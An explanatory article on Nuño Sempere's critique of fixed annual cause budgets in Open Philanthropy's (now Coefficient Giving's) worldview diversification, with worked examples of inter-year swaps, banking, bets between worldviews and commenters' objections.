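# Nuño Sempere's "A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification"

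## How Open Philanthropy divides money between worldviews

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, a blog post Nuño Sempere published on 25 April 2023, argues that a funder who gives each cause a set sum every year will value the causes inconsistently over time, and could do more good in all of them by moving money around. Sempere is a forecaster who then worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which was developing ways to estimate the relative value of different projects. The same text appeared on 15 May on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, under the username NunoSempere (2023).

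The post criticised a practice of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker whose main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said in the announcement that it had given over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It funds malaria prevention, better conditions for farmed hens and research on the dangers of advanced AI, among other work. There is no agreed unit for comparing these causes, so it uses worldview diversification to decide how to divide its money among them.

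### The case for spreading the money

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, set out the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality, or the right way to handle uncertainty, and in practice the three are hard to separate. A worldview differs from a cause area, which is a field of giving such as global health, farm animal welfare or AI risk. For example, someone whose worldview includes the belief that animals matter a good deal will probably spend in the cause area of farm animal welfare. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

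Karnofsky's main example compares campaigns for hens with malaria prevention. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at corporations could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, so each one costs a cent.

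The comparison then depends on how much a year of a hen's life is worth relative to a year of a human's. A donor who values them equally would conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. A donor who values the human year 10 to 100 times as much would conclude that they do 100 to 1,000 times as much good, and a donor who thinks that chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way would conclude that they do none. The two uses of money do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio would fall in such a narrow range.

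On its face, this is an argument for giving all the money to one worldview, and Karnofsky took it seriously. Investors usually hedge to avoid going bankrupt, but a philanthropist does not go bankrupt by accomplishing nothing, and Open Philanthropy aimed to care only about the expected amount of good. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right would seem to justify giving it all the money.

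Karnofsky first replied that the uncertainty is deep. Intelligent, reasonable people know the arguments for each of these worldviews and still reject them, and Karnofsky could imagine coming to regard any of them as the best after more careful thought. Karnofsky distinguished this uncertainty from a low probability of a huge payoff and found it hard to model formally, but concluded from it that the plausible worldviews lie "in the same ballpark of expected value".

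That judgement matters because of the second consideration, diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that beyond that point ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in each of those others. Splitting the budget equally among all ten does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, more than the 2 × 5 = 10 units from spending it all on the best worldview.

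The advantage of diversifying is small, though, and with the same assumptions it disappears once the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest, since 2 × 9 and 9 + 9 are equal. For anyone who gives a hen even a hundredth of a human's weight, the gap between the hens and the bed nets is much larger than that. Karnofsky acknowledged that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The expected-value argument therefore depends heavily on the "ballpark" judgement, and a reader who does not share it will need some other reason to diversify.

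Karnofsky offered an argument for diversifying that does not require a common measure. He imagined that the worldviews belong to people with fundamentally different values, who negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows who will end up rich. (The philosopher John Rawls made the phrase famous; Karnofsky noted that his own version differs somewhat.) They might well agree that whoever gets the fortune should put some of it into the causes each of the others cares about most, up to the point of diminishing returns. The person who becomes rich loses about half of what the whole fortune could have achieved for their favourite cause, but everyone else gains enormously. A funder who honours that hypothetical agreement will diversify even if the parties' values cannot be measured on one scale.

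Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason for dividing its money, which was to preserve option value. Hiring specialists and learning a field takes years, so a foundation that expects its views to change benefits from already having staff in place if another worldview looks strongest in ten years. Working in several fields also makes the foundation useful to donors who do not share its best guess.

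None of this determines how much a funder should give to each cause. Karnofsky said explicitly that worldview diversification does not mean dividing money evenly, and that the foundation had not worked out a detailed framework for weighing worldviews against one another. At the time, it tended to fund each cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do better elsewhere, with direct cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. Karnofsky also said the practice made no sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

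### Buckets and their benchmarks

*Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy* later set out a more definite scheme. Sempere dates this post to 2017, but Open Philanthropy's list of posts dates it to 26 January 2018 and names Karnofsky as the author. The post contrasts two ways of allocating capital.

Under the "default approach", a funder picks one metric for all giving and makes the grants that score best. The funder accounts for moral uncertainty by weighting each possibility by its probability. If there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, the metric counts a chicken as 0.5% of a human. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens then scores higher than one that helps 1,000 humans to the same degree, while a grant that helps 100,000 chickens scores lower. The foundation objected that this procedure would probably commit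 nearly all its money to one worldview, based on a number that nobody knows how to justify.

Under the "diversifying approach", the funder divides its capital into buckets and spends each by the standards of one worldview. Open Philanthropy was mainly deciding between three worldviews. Longtermists judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilization. The other two worldviews are "near-termist". Near-termists judge grants by the good that one could in principle observe within about 50 years, or perhaps count future people only up to a cap. The human-centric version gives animals no weight, while the animal-inclusive version gives most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a human's weight. Longtermists also disagree about animals, but Open Philanthropy thought the practical implications overlapped enough to use one metric for both sides.

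The foundation thought the simplest arrangement, an equal split, was "blunt and unprincipled." It intended to give more money to worldviews it found more credible and to those with more at stake if true. For example, if worldview B has only a 20% chance of being right, but its giving opportunities would be 1,000 times as good as worldview A's if it is, there is a case for giving B more than 20% of the money. The foundation also considered allowing deals between worldviews.

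Open Philanthropy's planned allocations were tentative. Longtermist buckets would probably receive at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that relies on simple reasoning and no exotic claims, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. This was more a commitment than a worldview, and Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying explanation of why it mattered, only a strong intuition that the board shared. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for five years or so, largely to build expertise and connections. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial but unspecified amount.

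The separate benchmarks are the part of the 2018 scheme that matters most for Sempere's argument. The foundation had previously used one benchmark to decide whether to make a grant now or keep the money for later. From then on, staff would compare a grant with the "last dollar" in its own bucket, meaning the least valuable spending that the bucket would otherwise cover. A longtermist grant only had to beat the last longtermist dollar, so a grantmaker following the rule never had to compare it with spending on hens or malaria.

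The foundation wanted one exception to strict maximising, which it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. If a funder can do a huge and unusual amount of good according to one worldview, while giving up only a modest and ordinary amount according to another, it should do so. The example again involved chickens, this time with a funder that has $100 million to spend. Cage-free reforms improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human-year, so the reforms are worth 5 human-years per dollar. GiveWell's charities improve one human-year per $500. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual opportunity to help people, but less than half as good as the reforms, so a strict maximiser would turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there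 was a strong intuitive case for funding it, but conceded that it was unclear how to apply the principle in practice.

Sempere quotes both the passage on benchmarks and the outlier principle as signs that the foundation had become inconsistent, and calls the approach "inelegant". Sempere thinks explicit exchange rates between causes would work better.

The foundation has since moved further from a common metric. Coefficient Giving's explainer *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one (listed among December 2025's new publications in Klemin 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*). In 2016 the foundation's first argument for diversifying was expected value. It now finds the most compelling case in moral philosophy, because worldviews disagree about what kind of thing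 matters and so may share no scale. It generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and claims no precise formula. It accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", but this concession does not obviously cover changes that would be better by every standard at once.

### The simple version and the real one

Sempere's model is much simpler. It consists only of cause areas, each with a set amount of money per year.

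One difference is that Open Philanthropy's buckets are meant to approximate worldviews, not causes, as MichaelStJules pointed out in a comment on Nuño Sempere's Forum post. Open Philanthropy has an animal-inclusive bucket but no animal-only bucket. If helping people became more cost-effective by animal-inclusive standards, that bucket's money could go to people, which a fixed budget for animal welfare would not allow. Sempere accepted this point.

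The yearly sums also change, sometimes sharply. Good Ventures (2021) raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years. The 2022 figure was $350 million. In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Berger and Oehlsen then cut the rate back to $100 million a year. The foundation had revisited the split between catastrophic risks and global health because assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021 and opportunities to reduce those risks had grown.

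Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put GiveWell's portion at a little over 10% of 2026 giving, close to the old figure for straightforward charity. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described the increase as a "one-off surge", made mainly because the foundation expected much more money to arrive in future. GiveWell's programmes can absorb large sums, so the foundation adjusts their funding more readily than other parts of its budget, and the swings exaggerate how much the whole budget for a worldview changes. They are still hard to reconcile with a fixed annual amount.

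The 2018 shares were mostly shares of capital, which can be spent sooner or later. The 10% for straightforward charity combined 5% of whatever the foundation gave each year with 5% of all available capital, for use whenever it would do the most good.

Yet the simple version does resemble Open Philanthropy's practice in some ways. The $50 million floors for science and policy are close to a fixed annual sum for each field, and the 2018 update favoured stable annual budgets for specialist staff. Berger and Oehlsen reported in 2023 that the global health and wellbeing team still thought largely in terms of annual programme budgets, and that promises made in earlier years accounted for roughly 75% of its projected internal spending for 2024. Replying to a critic that year, Oehlsen, who led that team, said the foundation tried to equalise marginal returns within farm animal welfare and within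 its human-centred work, but kept a separate bar for each. It had not decided whether it should equalise returns between the two.

Within global health, Coefficient Giving now reasons much as Sempere does. It sent GiveWell the extra money in 2026 partly to bring GiveWell's funding bar level with its own, because it saw that a difference between the bars would mean "leaving impact on the table". It does not apply that reasoning across worldviews, where it doubts that there is a common unit for comparison.

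Sempere did not claim to know how closely the foundation's actual decisions follow the simple version, admitting to "little insight into the inner workings of Open Philanthropy". Sempere described the real scheme as similar in spirit but probably more sophisticated, and gave annoyance, more than hope of changing the foundation's mind, as the main reason for writing.

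## Why fixed yearly budgets miss gains for every cause

Sempere starts from what a funder's choices imply about its values. Suppose a foundation supports two causes, which Sempere calls green and red. A unit of green might be a year of healthy human life, and a unit of red a small cut in the risk of human extinction. The foundation gives each cause a fixed sum, ranks the grants within each cause by how much good they do per dollar, and funds them in order until that cause's money runs out.

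The useful grants to compare are the last one each budget covers and the first one it does not. We can assume each costs one unit of money. In Sempere's example, the last green grant funded yields 10 greens, and the next one on the list would have yielded 5. The last red grant funded yields 3 reds, and the next would have yielded 2.

The foundation has therefore spent a unit on 10 greens that could have bought 2 reds. If its choices reflect its values, it values a green at more than 0.2 reds. It has also spent a unit on 3 reds that could have bought 5 greens, so by the same reasoning it values a green at less than 0.6 reds. The staff don't have to believe either of these things, because with fixed budgets they never have to compare greens with reds. But a funder with one consistent set of values would have to value a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 reds to pick the same grants.

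### The second year

Fixed budgets do no harm in a single year. Sempere then supposes that the next year brings worse green opportunities and better red ones, while the budgets stay the same. The foundation now funds green grants lower on the list than before and rejects red grants better than some it funded the previous year. The post shows the second year only in pictures, so the numbers here for that year are illustrative.

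| Yield per unit of money | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Last green grant funded | 10 greens | 4 greens |
| Next green grant, unfunded | 5 greens | 2 greens |
| Last red grant funded | 3 reds | 9 reds |
| Next red grant, unfunded | 2 reds | 8 reds |
| Implied value of one green | 0.2 to 0.6 reds | 2 to 4.5 reds |

In year two the foundation prefers 4 greens to 8 reds and 9 reds to 2 greens, so it must value a green at more than 2 reds but less than 4.5. No single value for a green is consistent with its choices in both years.

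This inconsistency means the foundation achieves less in both causes than it could. If it moves one unit from red to green in year one, it loses 3 reds and gains 5 greens. If it moves one unit back in year two, it loses 4 greens and gains 8 reds. Each cause still receives the same total over the two years, but the foundation ends up with 1 more green and 5 more reds. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standard and none worse off.

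In general, a swap between years can benefit both causes when one year's upper bound on the implied value of a green lies below the other year's lower bound. If G and R are the yields of the last funded green and red grants, and g and r are those of the next unfunded ones, the implied value of a green lies between r/G and R/g reds. If the red budget gives up one unit in year one and gets k units back in year two, green gains g₁ − kG₂ and red gains kr₂ − R₁. Both gains are positive when k lies between R₁/r₂ and g₁/G₂, and such a k exists exactly when R₁/g₁ < r₂/G₂. In the example, k can be anything between 3/8 and 5/4, so an even exchange (k = 1) works. If the two years' ranges for the value of a green overlap, a single exchange rate can account for both years' choices, and no swap of this kind helps both causes.

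A funder using any single rate in the gap between the ranges, from 0.6 to 2 reds per green, would have made both moves without thinking about trades. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, reached a similar result about moral uncertainty in a case without budgets. Someone divides their credence equally between two moral theories and expects to read a new argument that will move it to 60–40, in a direction they cannot predict. If the argument favours the first theory, they will choose between an act worth 5 by that theory and 1 by the other, and an act worth 4 by both. If it favours the second, they will face the same choice with the two theories' values swapped.

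A person who always follows the theory they find more credible takes the lopsided act either way. But if a given theory is true, the argument will favour it only 60% of the time, so this policy's expected value by that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the other act would be worth 4 by both theories. Gustafsson shows that several other methods that avoid comparing stakes across theories fail in the same way. Maximising expected moral value with one exchange rate between the theories avoids the failure as long as the rate never changes, even if it is arbitrary. Sempere sees the same inconsistency in the sortition model from *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, in which a person with 20% credence in a moral theory follows it in a randomly chosen 20% of cases.

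### What the example assumes

The swap requires grants that divide neatly. If the next green grant needs two units, moving one unit buys nothing.

The example also assumes that a good is equally valuable in either year. The green side gives up 4 greens in year two for 5 now, so it loses if a green in year two is worth more than 1.25 greens today. The red side waits, so it loses if a red in year two is worth less than 0.375 of a red today. A funder who thinks that early work on a problem compounds may well hold such a view about some causes.

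The most demanding assumption is foresight, because the foundation has to make the first transfer before it has seen the second year's grants. Suppose there is an even chance that year two will repeat year one. If green returns a full unit either way, it ends up 2 greens worse off on average, because half the time that unit would have bought 10 greens. A fixed repayment of between 0.6 and about 0.71 units still leaves both causes better off on average, but with a repayment of 0.65 the expected gains are only 0.45 greens and 0.25 reds.

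Sempere acknowledges that the post assumes funders can estimate the value of grants in advance, and also the relative value of progress in different causes, and that they cannot yet do either. The swap itself needs only the first kind of estimate, since it compares greens with greens and reds with reds. It therefore works even if one cause's unit is worth far more than the other's, as a small reduction in extinction risk may be worth far more than a year of healthy life. But even the first kind of estimate is hard to make. Sempere describes estimation as fairly advanced in global health, nascent in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative longtermist work, so a foundation would have most trouble recognising a lean year in longtermist work. Better estimates also cost money, which could in principle cancel out the gain. Sempere doubts that it would, putting the cost below $10 million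 for a foundation with tens of billions.

### Moving a cause's money between years

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under Sempere's Forum post that the missed gains have nothing to do with worldview diversification, since a funder with a single worldview also misses them if it spends the same amount every year. In the example, a foundation that cared only about greens would turn down a grant worth 5 in year one and pay for one worth 4 in year two. Ngo proposed letting each worldview "donate to, or steal from, its own budget in other years", which amounts to banking.

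If the green bucket moves one unit of spending from year two to year one, it gains 5 greens and loses 4. If the red bucket saves one unit from year one for year two, it loses 3 reds and gains 8. The result is +1 green and +5 reds, the same as from the swap. The swap amounts to an interest-free loan from the red bucket to the green one, and each bucket could have reached the same position with access to its own past and future money.

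Ngo's diagnosis also covers losses that Sempere's test would miss. Suppose every grant in year two does three times as much good as its counterpart in year one. The implied value of a green is still 0.2 to 0.6 reds, so the funder's values look consistent, yet both causes would gain from saving, which fixed yearly budgets prevent. Saving one unit from the green bucket for year two would lose 10 greens and gain 15, and saving one from the red bucket would lose 3 reds and gain 6.

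Sempere answered "Good point!" and switched to a different objection, that relative values would still be "dangling", meaning that bargaining or circumstance would set them rather than what the funder values. Sempere added that some bets between worldviews would still be impossible for a bucket that could only borrow from itself. The switch makes sense because once each bucket has equalized its own marginal returns across years, the ratio between the two causes' marginal returns is also the same every year, so the inconsistency over time disappears. But that ratio still depends on how the funder happened to divide the money at the start.

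Saving alone will not always capture these gains. Suppose all the year-two yields in the table were divided by ten, so that the last funded grants yield 0.4 greens and 0.9 reds, and the next ones 0.2 greens and 0.8 reds. The implied value of a green in year two is still 2 to 4.5 reds, which is inconsistent with its value in year one, but neither bucket now gains by saving. Moving a unit of the red budget from year one to year two loses 3 reds and gains only 0.8. Both buckets would do better by spending earlier, but they cannot both borrow from each other.

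If the foundation has an endowment, each bucket can draw on it. Bringing one unit forward gains the green bucket 4.6 greens and the red bucket 1.1 reds. Without an endowment, the buckets have to trade unequal amounts for both to gain. Suppose the red bucket gives the green bucket 1 unit in year one and receives 5 in year two. If yields hold steady over all five units, green gains 5 greens and loses 5 × 0.4 = 2, for a net gain of 3, while red loses 3 reds and gains 5 × 0.8 = 4, for a net gain of 1. A one-for-one exchange would leave red worse off by 2.2 reds. Any repayment between 3.75 and 12.5 units benefits both buckets. That interest rate would be absurd by ordinary standards, but it is sensible here because money does so much less good a year later.

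Open Philanthropy was in the endowed position, and its 2018 scheme already allowed banking in principle, since the buckets held capital rather than only yearly sums. Half of the straightforward-charity allocation could go out at any time, and Open Philanthropy let GiveWell choose how fast to spend that half, from using it up in 5 years to taking more than 50. GiveWell chose a pace near the fast end because it thought the advantages of giving early outweighed the expected investment returns, but it wanted to keep some money back in case unusually good opportunities appeared.

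Later arrangements were similarly flexible. The $300 million that Berger and Oehlsen announced in 2023 covered three years, and GiveWell could choose when to spend it. GiveWell had earlier expected to carry over about $110 million of its 2021 money from Open Philanthropy, though it ended up spending all but about $20 million. Ngo's remedy was therefore partly in place before Sempere wrote, at least in this part of the foundation's giving. These examples all come from global health, where estimates are best, and they do not show that every bucket had the same freedom.

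### Changing totals and stable budgets

Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, raised two problems with Sempere's proposal to equalise marginal values across causes and years. One is that total funding changes. When it falls, as it did for many of these causes after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, funders drop their weaker grants, so the marginal grant in every cause should be better than it was the year before. Tadepalli saw no clear way to decide which marginal values would then count as consistent.

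Open Philanthropy reasons the same way. It described ranking grants by cost-effectiveness and funding them from the top until the money ran out, so having less money means a higher bar for funding. Partway through 2022, it changed its bar for global health and wellbeing, explaining that a fall in the stock market had reduced its available assets.

This objection is a good reason not to demand the same yield per dollar every year, but it does less to excuse inconsistent relative values. If a fall in funding doubles the marginal yield in both causes, the ratio between them stays the same. It excuses the funder only to the extent that the funder could not have foreseen the change in funding. Sempere replied that the post had assumed known funding for simplicity, and that a funder facing uncertainty could use expected marginal values. That would require forecasting infrastructure that did not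 exist, but Sempere still did not think the answer would look like worldview diversification.

Totals can also rise predictably. A BusinessDay column, *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, relays an interview with Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving. It reports that the foundation's annual giving had passed a billion dollars, and that the foundation expected it to grow by half that year and again the next. If good opportunities don't grow as fast as the money, marginal yields will fall in every cause at once. That resembles the second example above, where both buckets gain by spending earlier, and it fits the foundation's decision to bring money forward for GiveWell in 2026.

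Tadepalli considered the other difficulty more important, which is that organisations need funding they can count on. If the animal welfare budget went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years, it would be very hard to get any animal welfare group up and running. The yields in the example don't reflect this, because the grants available each year don't depend on what the funder did the year before. In practice, an organisation that closes in a lean year won't be there to fund in the next one.

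The 2018 update had argued for steady budgets, partly because specialist staff can plan better when they know roughly how much they will have to spend. Comparing every grant with every alternative would also be impractical, because one specialist has much of the foundation's knowledge about a grant, while other people have the knowledge needed to compare it with other causes. The foundation therefore preferred to judge how good the opportunities in a field tend to be, set a fairly stable budget and revisit it only periodically. If a cause's budget needed to change, the foundation might change it over several years, especially when making cuts. It also wanted to honour implicit commitments to grantees and to stay in a field long enough to see results.

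Open Philanthropy's experience with GiveWell supports some of this. Open Philanthropy once wanted, in principle, to fund every opportunity GiveWell found above its bar. The foundation reported that this made planning hard for GiveWell and could require the two organisations to keep their methods of assessing grants constantly aligned, so it moved to planned funding levels while still trying to keep the bars roughly similar over time. When Open Philanthropy had earlier modelled how quickly to spend, GiveWell preferred gradual growth to a sudden jump. In the model, a range of spending levels also looked nearly equally good. Where that holds, the gains Sempere says fixed budgets miss may be real but small.

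Sempere agreed that stability matters. A funder could estimate the relative value of committed and flexible money, or rebalance every few years instead of constantly. Sempere also said the post was mainly about the underlying framework, not how a funder carries it out. This fairly answers the objection that consistent values require wild swings in funding. It also narrows the claim, because a swap is a Pareto improvement only if each cause gains more than it loses from the disruption. In the first example, green gains only one unit, which modest disruption would cancel. Red has 5 to spare, so the foundation could still make the swap work by returning less than a full unit in year two. If both gains were small enough, though, disruption would leave no surplus to share.

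### When every worldview favours its own cause

In March 2024, a commenter called anormative raised a further objection under Sempere's *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), a Forum post that linked to several critical essays. The commenter suggested that the case for separate buckets rests on the seldom-stated assumption that, by any worldview's standards, giving to its own preferred cause always does the most good. If so, there would be no reason to spend one bucket's money on another's grants, and the deals Sempere proposed would be impossible or useless.

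In the most extreme version of the assumption, the green worldview values only greens and the red worldview values only reds. In each year, each side would rather spend a unit on its own cause than let the other side spend it. The swap still gives the green worldview 1 more green and the red worldview 5 more reds, because each gives up money when its own grants are relatively poor and gets money when they are better. The assumption rules out gifts between worldviews and exchanges within a single year, but not exchanges over time.

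Sempere replied, in essence, that even if every worldview favors its own marginal grants every year, shifting money between years can still get each one more of what it values. One of Sempere's examples was a malaria vaccine that makes the remaining work in global health less cost-effective. If the people managing a global health bucket expected the vaccine, they would have reason to spend more before it arrived and less afterwards, and could borrow from another worldview's bucket to do it. Sempere did not believe such trades happen in practice.

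## Letting worldviews trade, and the case of AI risk

Sempere's first repair keeps the separate buckets but lets them exchange money. It starts from the moral parliament, a model of moral uncertainty in which each view is a delegate with a share of the power. If each delegate has a budget and can trade, the parliament can capture gains that fixed yearly sums miss. The delegates might even agree on a permanent exchange rate between greens and reds and then act as a single agent. Sempere disliked letting bargaining set that rate, but accepted that trade would remove the inconsistency if the trades actually happened.

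Open Philanthropy had suggested much the same thing in its 2018 update. If the worldviews' goals can't be compared on a common scale, the foundation could picture the worldviews as separate agents who make deals. Its example was a deal about the risk that civilization permanently collapses within 100 years. If that risk seems to rise above X%, the longtermist buckets get more money than in the original split, and if it seems to fall below Y%, the near-termist buckets do. The foundation did not specify X and Y, but thought it easy to imagine values that both sides would accept.

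### Betting on how the world turns out

A deal like this can help both sides even if neither would gain by moving money between years. Suppose both sides think the risk is equally likely to prove high or low. By longtermist standards, an extra unit of money does 6 units of good if the risk is high and 2 if it is low. By near-termist standards, it does 4 either way. Under the deal, 1 unit of money moves from the near-termist bucket to the longtermist bucket if the risk proves high, and 2 units move the other way if it proves low.

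On average, the longtermist side gains half of 6 and loses half of 4, for a net gain of 1. The near-termist side loses half of 4 and gains half of 8, for a net gain of 2. Any longtermist payment between 1 and 3 units would leave both better off in expectation.

Banking money cannot achieve this. A longtermist bucket can hold money back until the risk is clearer, but it will have the same sum whichever way the risk turns out. It can have more money in the dangerous case and less in the safe one only if somebody takes the other side of the bet.

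The gain depends on money being more useful when the risk is high, which is likely but not certain. If the risk were high because nobody knew how to reduce it, the deal might send longtermists money when an extra dollar would achieve less than in a safer world. A trigger based on the quality of the available grants would avoid that problem, but the two sides would probably find it even harder to agree on how to measure that.

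Both sides can also want to bet because they disagree about the odds. If longtermists put the chance of high risk at 80% and near-termists put it at 20%, each side expects to win 0.6 units from an even bet of 1 unit. A funder who thinks the chance is 50% sees no gain in the bet, which only moves money from one side to the other. Worldviews in Open Philanthropy's sense include beliefs about facts, so its buckets could easily make bets of this second kind, and the funder would have little reason to welcome them.

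### Fairness agreements

Open Philanthropy also considered honouring hypothetical deals, which it called "fairness agreements". It could suppose that the two sides had struck the X% and Y% deal before anyone knew what the major catastrophic risks were, and enforce that deal now that the risks are known. The longtermist buckets would then get more if the risks are larger than one might reasonably have expected before looking into them. Open Philanthropy liked this as a way of sending money to buckets with unusually good opportunities.

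It expected longtermism to do well under such agreements. If its views on transformative AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, and other philanthropists were largely neglecting the work.

The update listed several ways to work out what the parties would have agreed. One is minimax relative concession, which minimizes the largest share that any side gives up of what it could have hoped for. Another rescales each worldview's values so that they vary by the same amount across the options. A funder might also correct for everyone else's giving. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, there would be a case for favouring the other. The foundation said it was "quite unsettled" about how to identify such deals in practice.

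Unlike a real bet, which both sides expect to gain from when they make it, a fairness agreement does not produce a Pareto improvement, because by the time a funder applies it, the outcome is known and one bucket loses money. The funder must also decide what would have been reasonable to expect beforehand while already knowing the outcome, which leaves a lot of room to justify a division the funder wanted anyway.

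### Who owns the money and who enforces the deal

In a comment under Sempere's post, Michael St Jules recommended the Property Rights Approach, a more formal scheme that the philosopher Harry Lloyd developed. It gives a representative of each moral theory a share of the resources in proportion to the funder's credence in that theory. The representatives can trade, or borrow when one has a more urgent use for the money, but only if everyone involved in the deal agrees. St Jules thought the approach need not miss Pareto improvements "as long as you can force Pareto optimal cooperation", but said it still had problems to work out.

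That condition is hard to meet, because an owner can refuse a good deal in the hope of a better one. In the bet above, the near-termist side would want a payment close to 3 units and the longtermist side one close to 1, and they could argue until the chance to bet had passed. A funder could impose a figure, but would then be deciding how to share the gains, and the representatives would no longer fully own their money.

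Shares based on credence alone also leave out the stakes, which Open Philanthropy wanted to take into account. A worldview with a lot at stake could get more than its share only by offering the others something they wanted.

Besides making loans and bets, the owners of buckets could pool their money on a project that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two equal buckets each have a best grant that does 10 units of good by their own standards, and a shared project does 6 units by either bucket's standards for the same money. If both fund the shared project, each gets 12 units instead of 10. With equal contributions and no diminishing returns, the shared project has to be at least half as good as each side's favourite, by that side's standards. That is a demanding condition for worldviews as far apart as these, though some work might meet it. Open Philanthropy thought it possible that near-termist,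 human-centric standards alone could justify some work on global catastrophic risks.

Two buckets could also agree to stop undermining each other's goals. People tend to eat more meat as they become richer, so a programme that raises incomes may increase factory farming. The animal-inclusive bucket might pay the human-centric one to choose a different programme that helps people nearly as much.

A pooled grant is complete once both sides have paid, while a loan or a bet leaves one side waiting for payment. Enforcement ought to be easier within one foundation, because Open Philanthropy left the final decision on dividing capital to the funders of Good Ventures, who could make a bucket pay. But those funders can also change their minds about the worldviews. Suppose the global health bucket lends money to the AI bucket, which uses it so well that the funders permanently raise its share. The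 AI bucket repays the loan, but the global health bucket's future budgets shrink. If the AI bucket's forecasts fail instead, the funders may cut its share so far that it cannot repay. A new pandemic threat may also lead the borrower's staff to sincerely think that dealing with it matters more than repaying the loan.

Another commenter, zchuang, asked why the trades had to happen inside Open Philanthropy, since trade works best with more participants. Independent donors could trade with one another and might get better terms, but nobody could make them repay their debts.

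### Borrowing from farm animals to reduce AI risk

Richard Ngo, who had proposed banking, thought trade between worldviews was a good addition because it avoids some of the drawbacks of lending and borrowing. But he warned against relying on the people who hold a worldview to judge how much weight it should get. Suppose that people who hold the AI risk worldview become more alarmed every year. They borrow increasing amounts from the farm animal bucket and promise to repay once they become less alarmed, which may never happen. The buckets exist partly to protect the farm animal worldview in case the AI risk worldview is "totally wrong/unhinged", so a funder cannot assume that the borrowers are as likely to become less alarmed as more.

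This is a strong objection to any loan that the borrower repays only after a change of mind. People who handle evidence well cannot expect, on balance, to become more alarmed, because they would already be more alarmed now. People who are mistaken may become more alarmed every year whatever happens. The lender sees the same run of upward revisions in both cases. The X% and Y% deal has this weakness too if longtermist staff estimate the risk. A loan with a fixed repayment date and a ceiling is much safer, because the farm animal side knows in advance the most it can lose.

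Ngo suggested that the AI risk side should make concrete predictions about what would make it more or less alarmed. He added that this would no longer be a simple scheme and that working out the right predictions would take new intellectual work.

Some of those predictions would be fairly easy to score. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had been strikingly more accurate than Berger had. Berger spent most of the previous decade on global health and wellbeing and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. If the two sides had bet on the pace of AI progress, the AI side would probably have won money fairly.

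But rapid progress does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe or that grants can make one less likely, and a sceptical lender would mainly doubt those two claims. Useful bets on either are hard to write. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect, and another year without one would do little to show who is right, since both sides expected it.

Sempere answered Ngo by pointing to a consequence of refusing to lend. As the AI risk side becomes more alarmed, the funder gives up more and more risk reduction, by that side's estimate, for each additional year of good life for a farm animal. Suppose a unit of money always buys one such year, and the AI risk side thinks the same unit would buy 1 unit of risk reduction this year, 3 next year and 10 the year after. With fixed budgets, the funder would give up ten times as much risk reduction for a year of animal life in the third year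 as in the first, which Sempere found "very unappealing."

The argument shows that protecting a bucket means giving up value elsewhere, and that the loss is greater if the alarm about AI risk is justified. But the estimates of that loss come from the AI risk side, and the bucket is protected because those estimates may be badly wrong. Even so, a funder can discount them heavily and still find that the expected loss has increased. If there is a one-in-five chance that the figure has risen to 10, and otherwise it is still 1, the expected loss is 2.8. That should trouble a funder who reasons in expected values, but it has less force for one who set up buckets out of distrust of such calculations.

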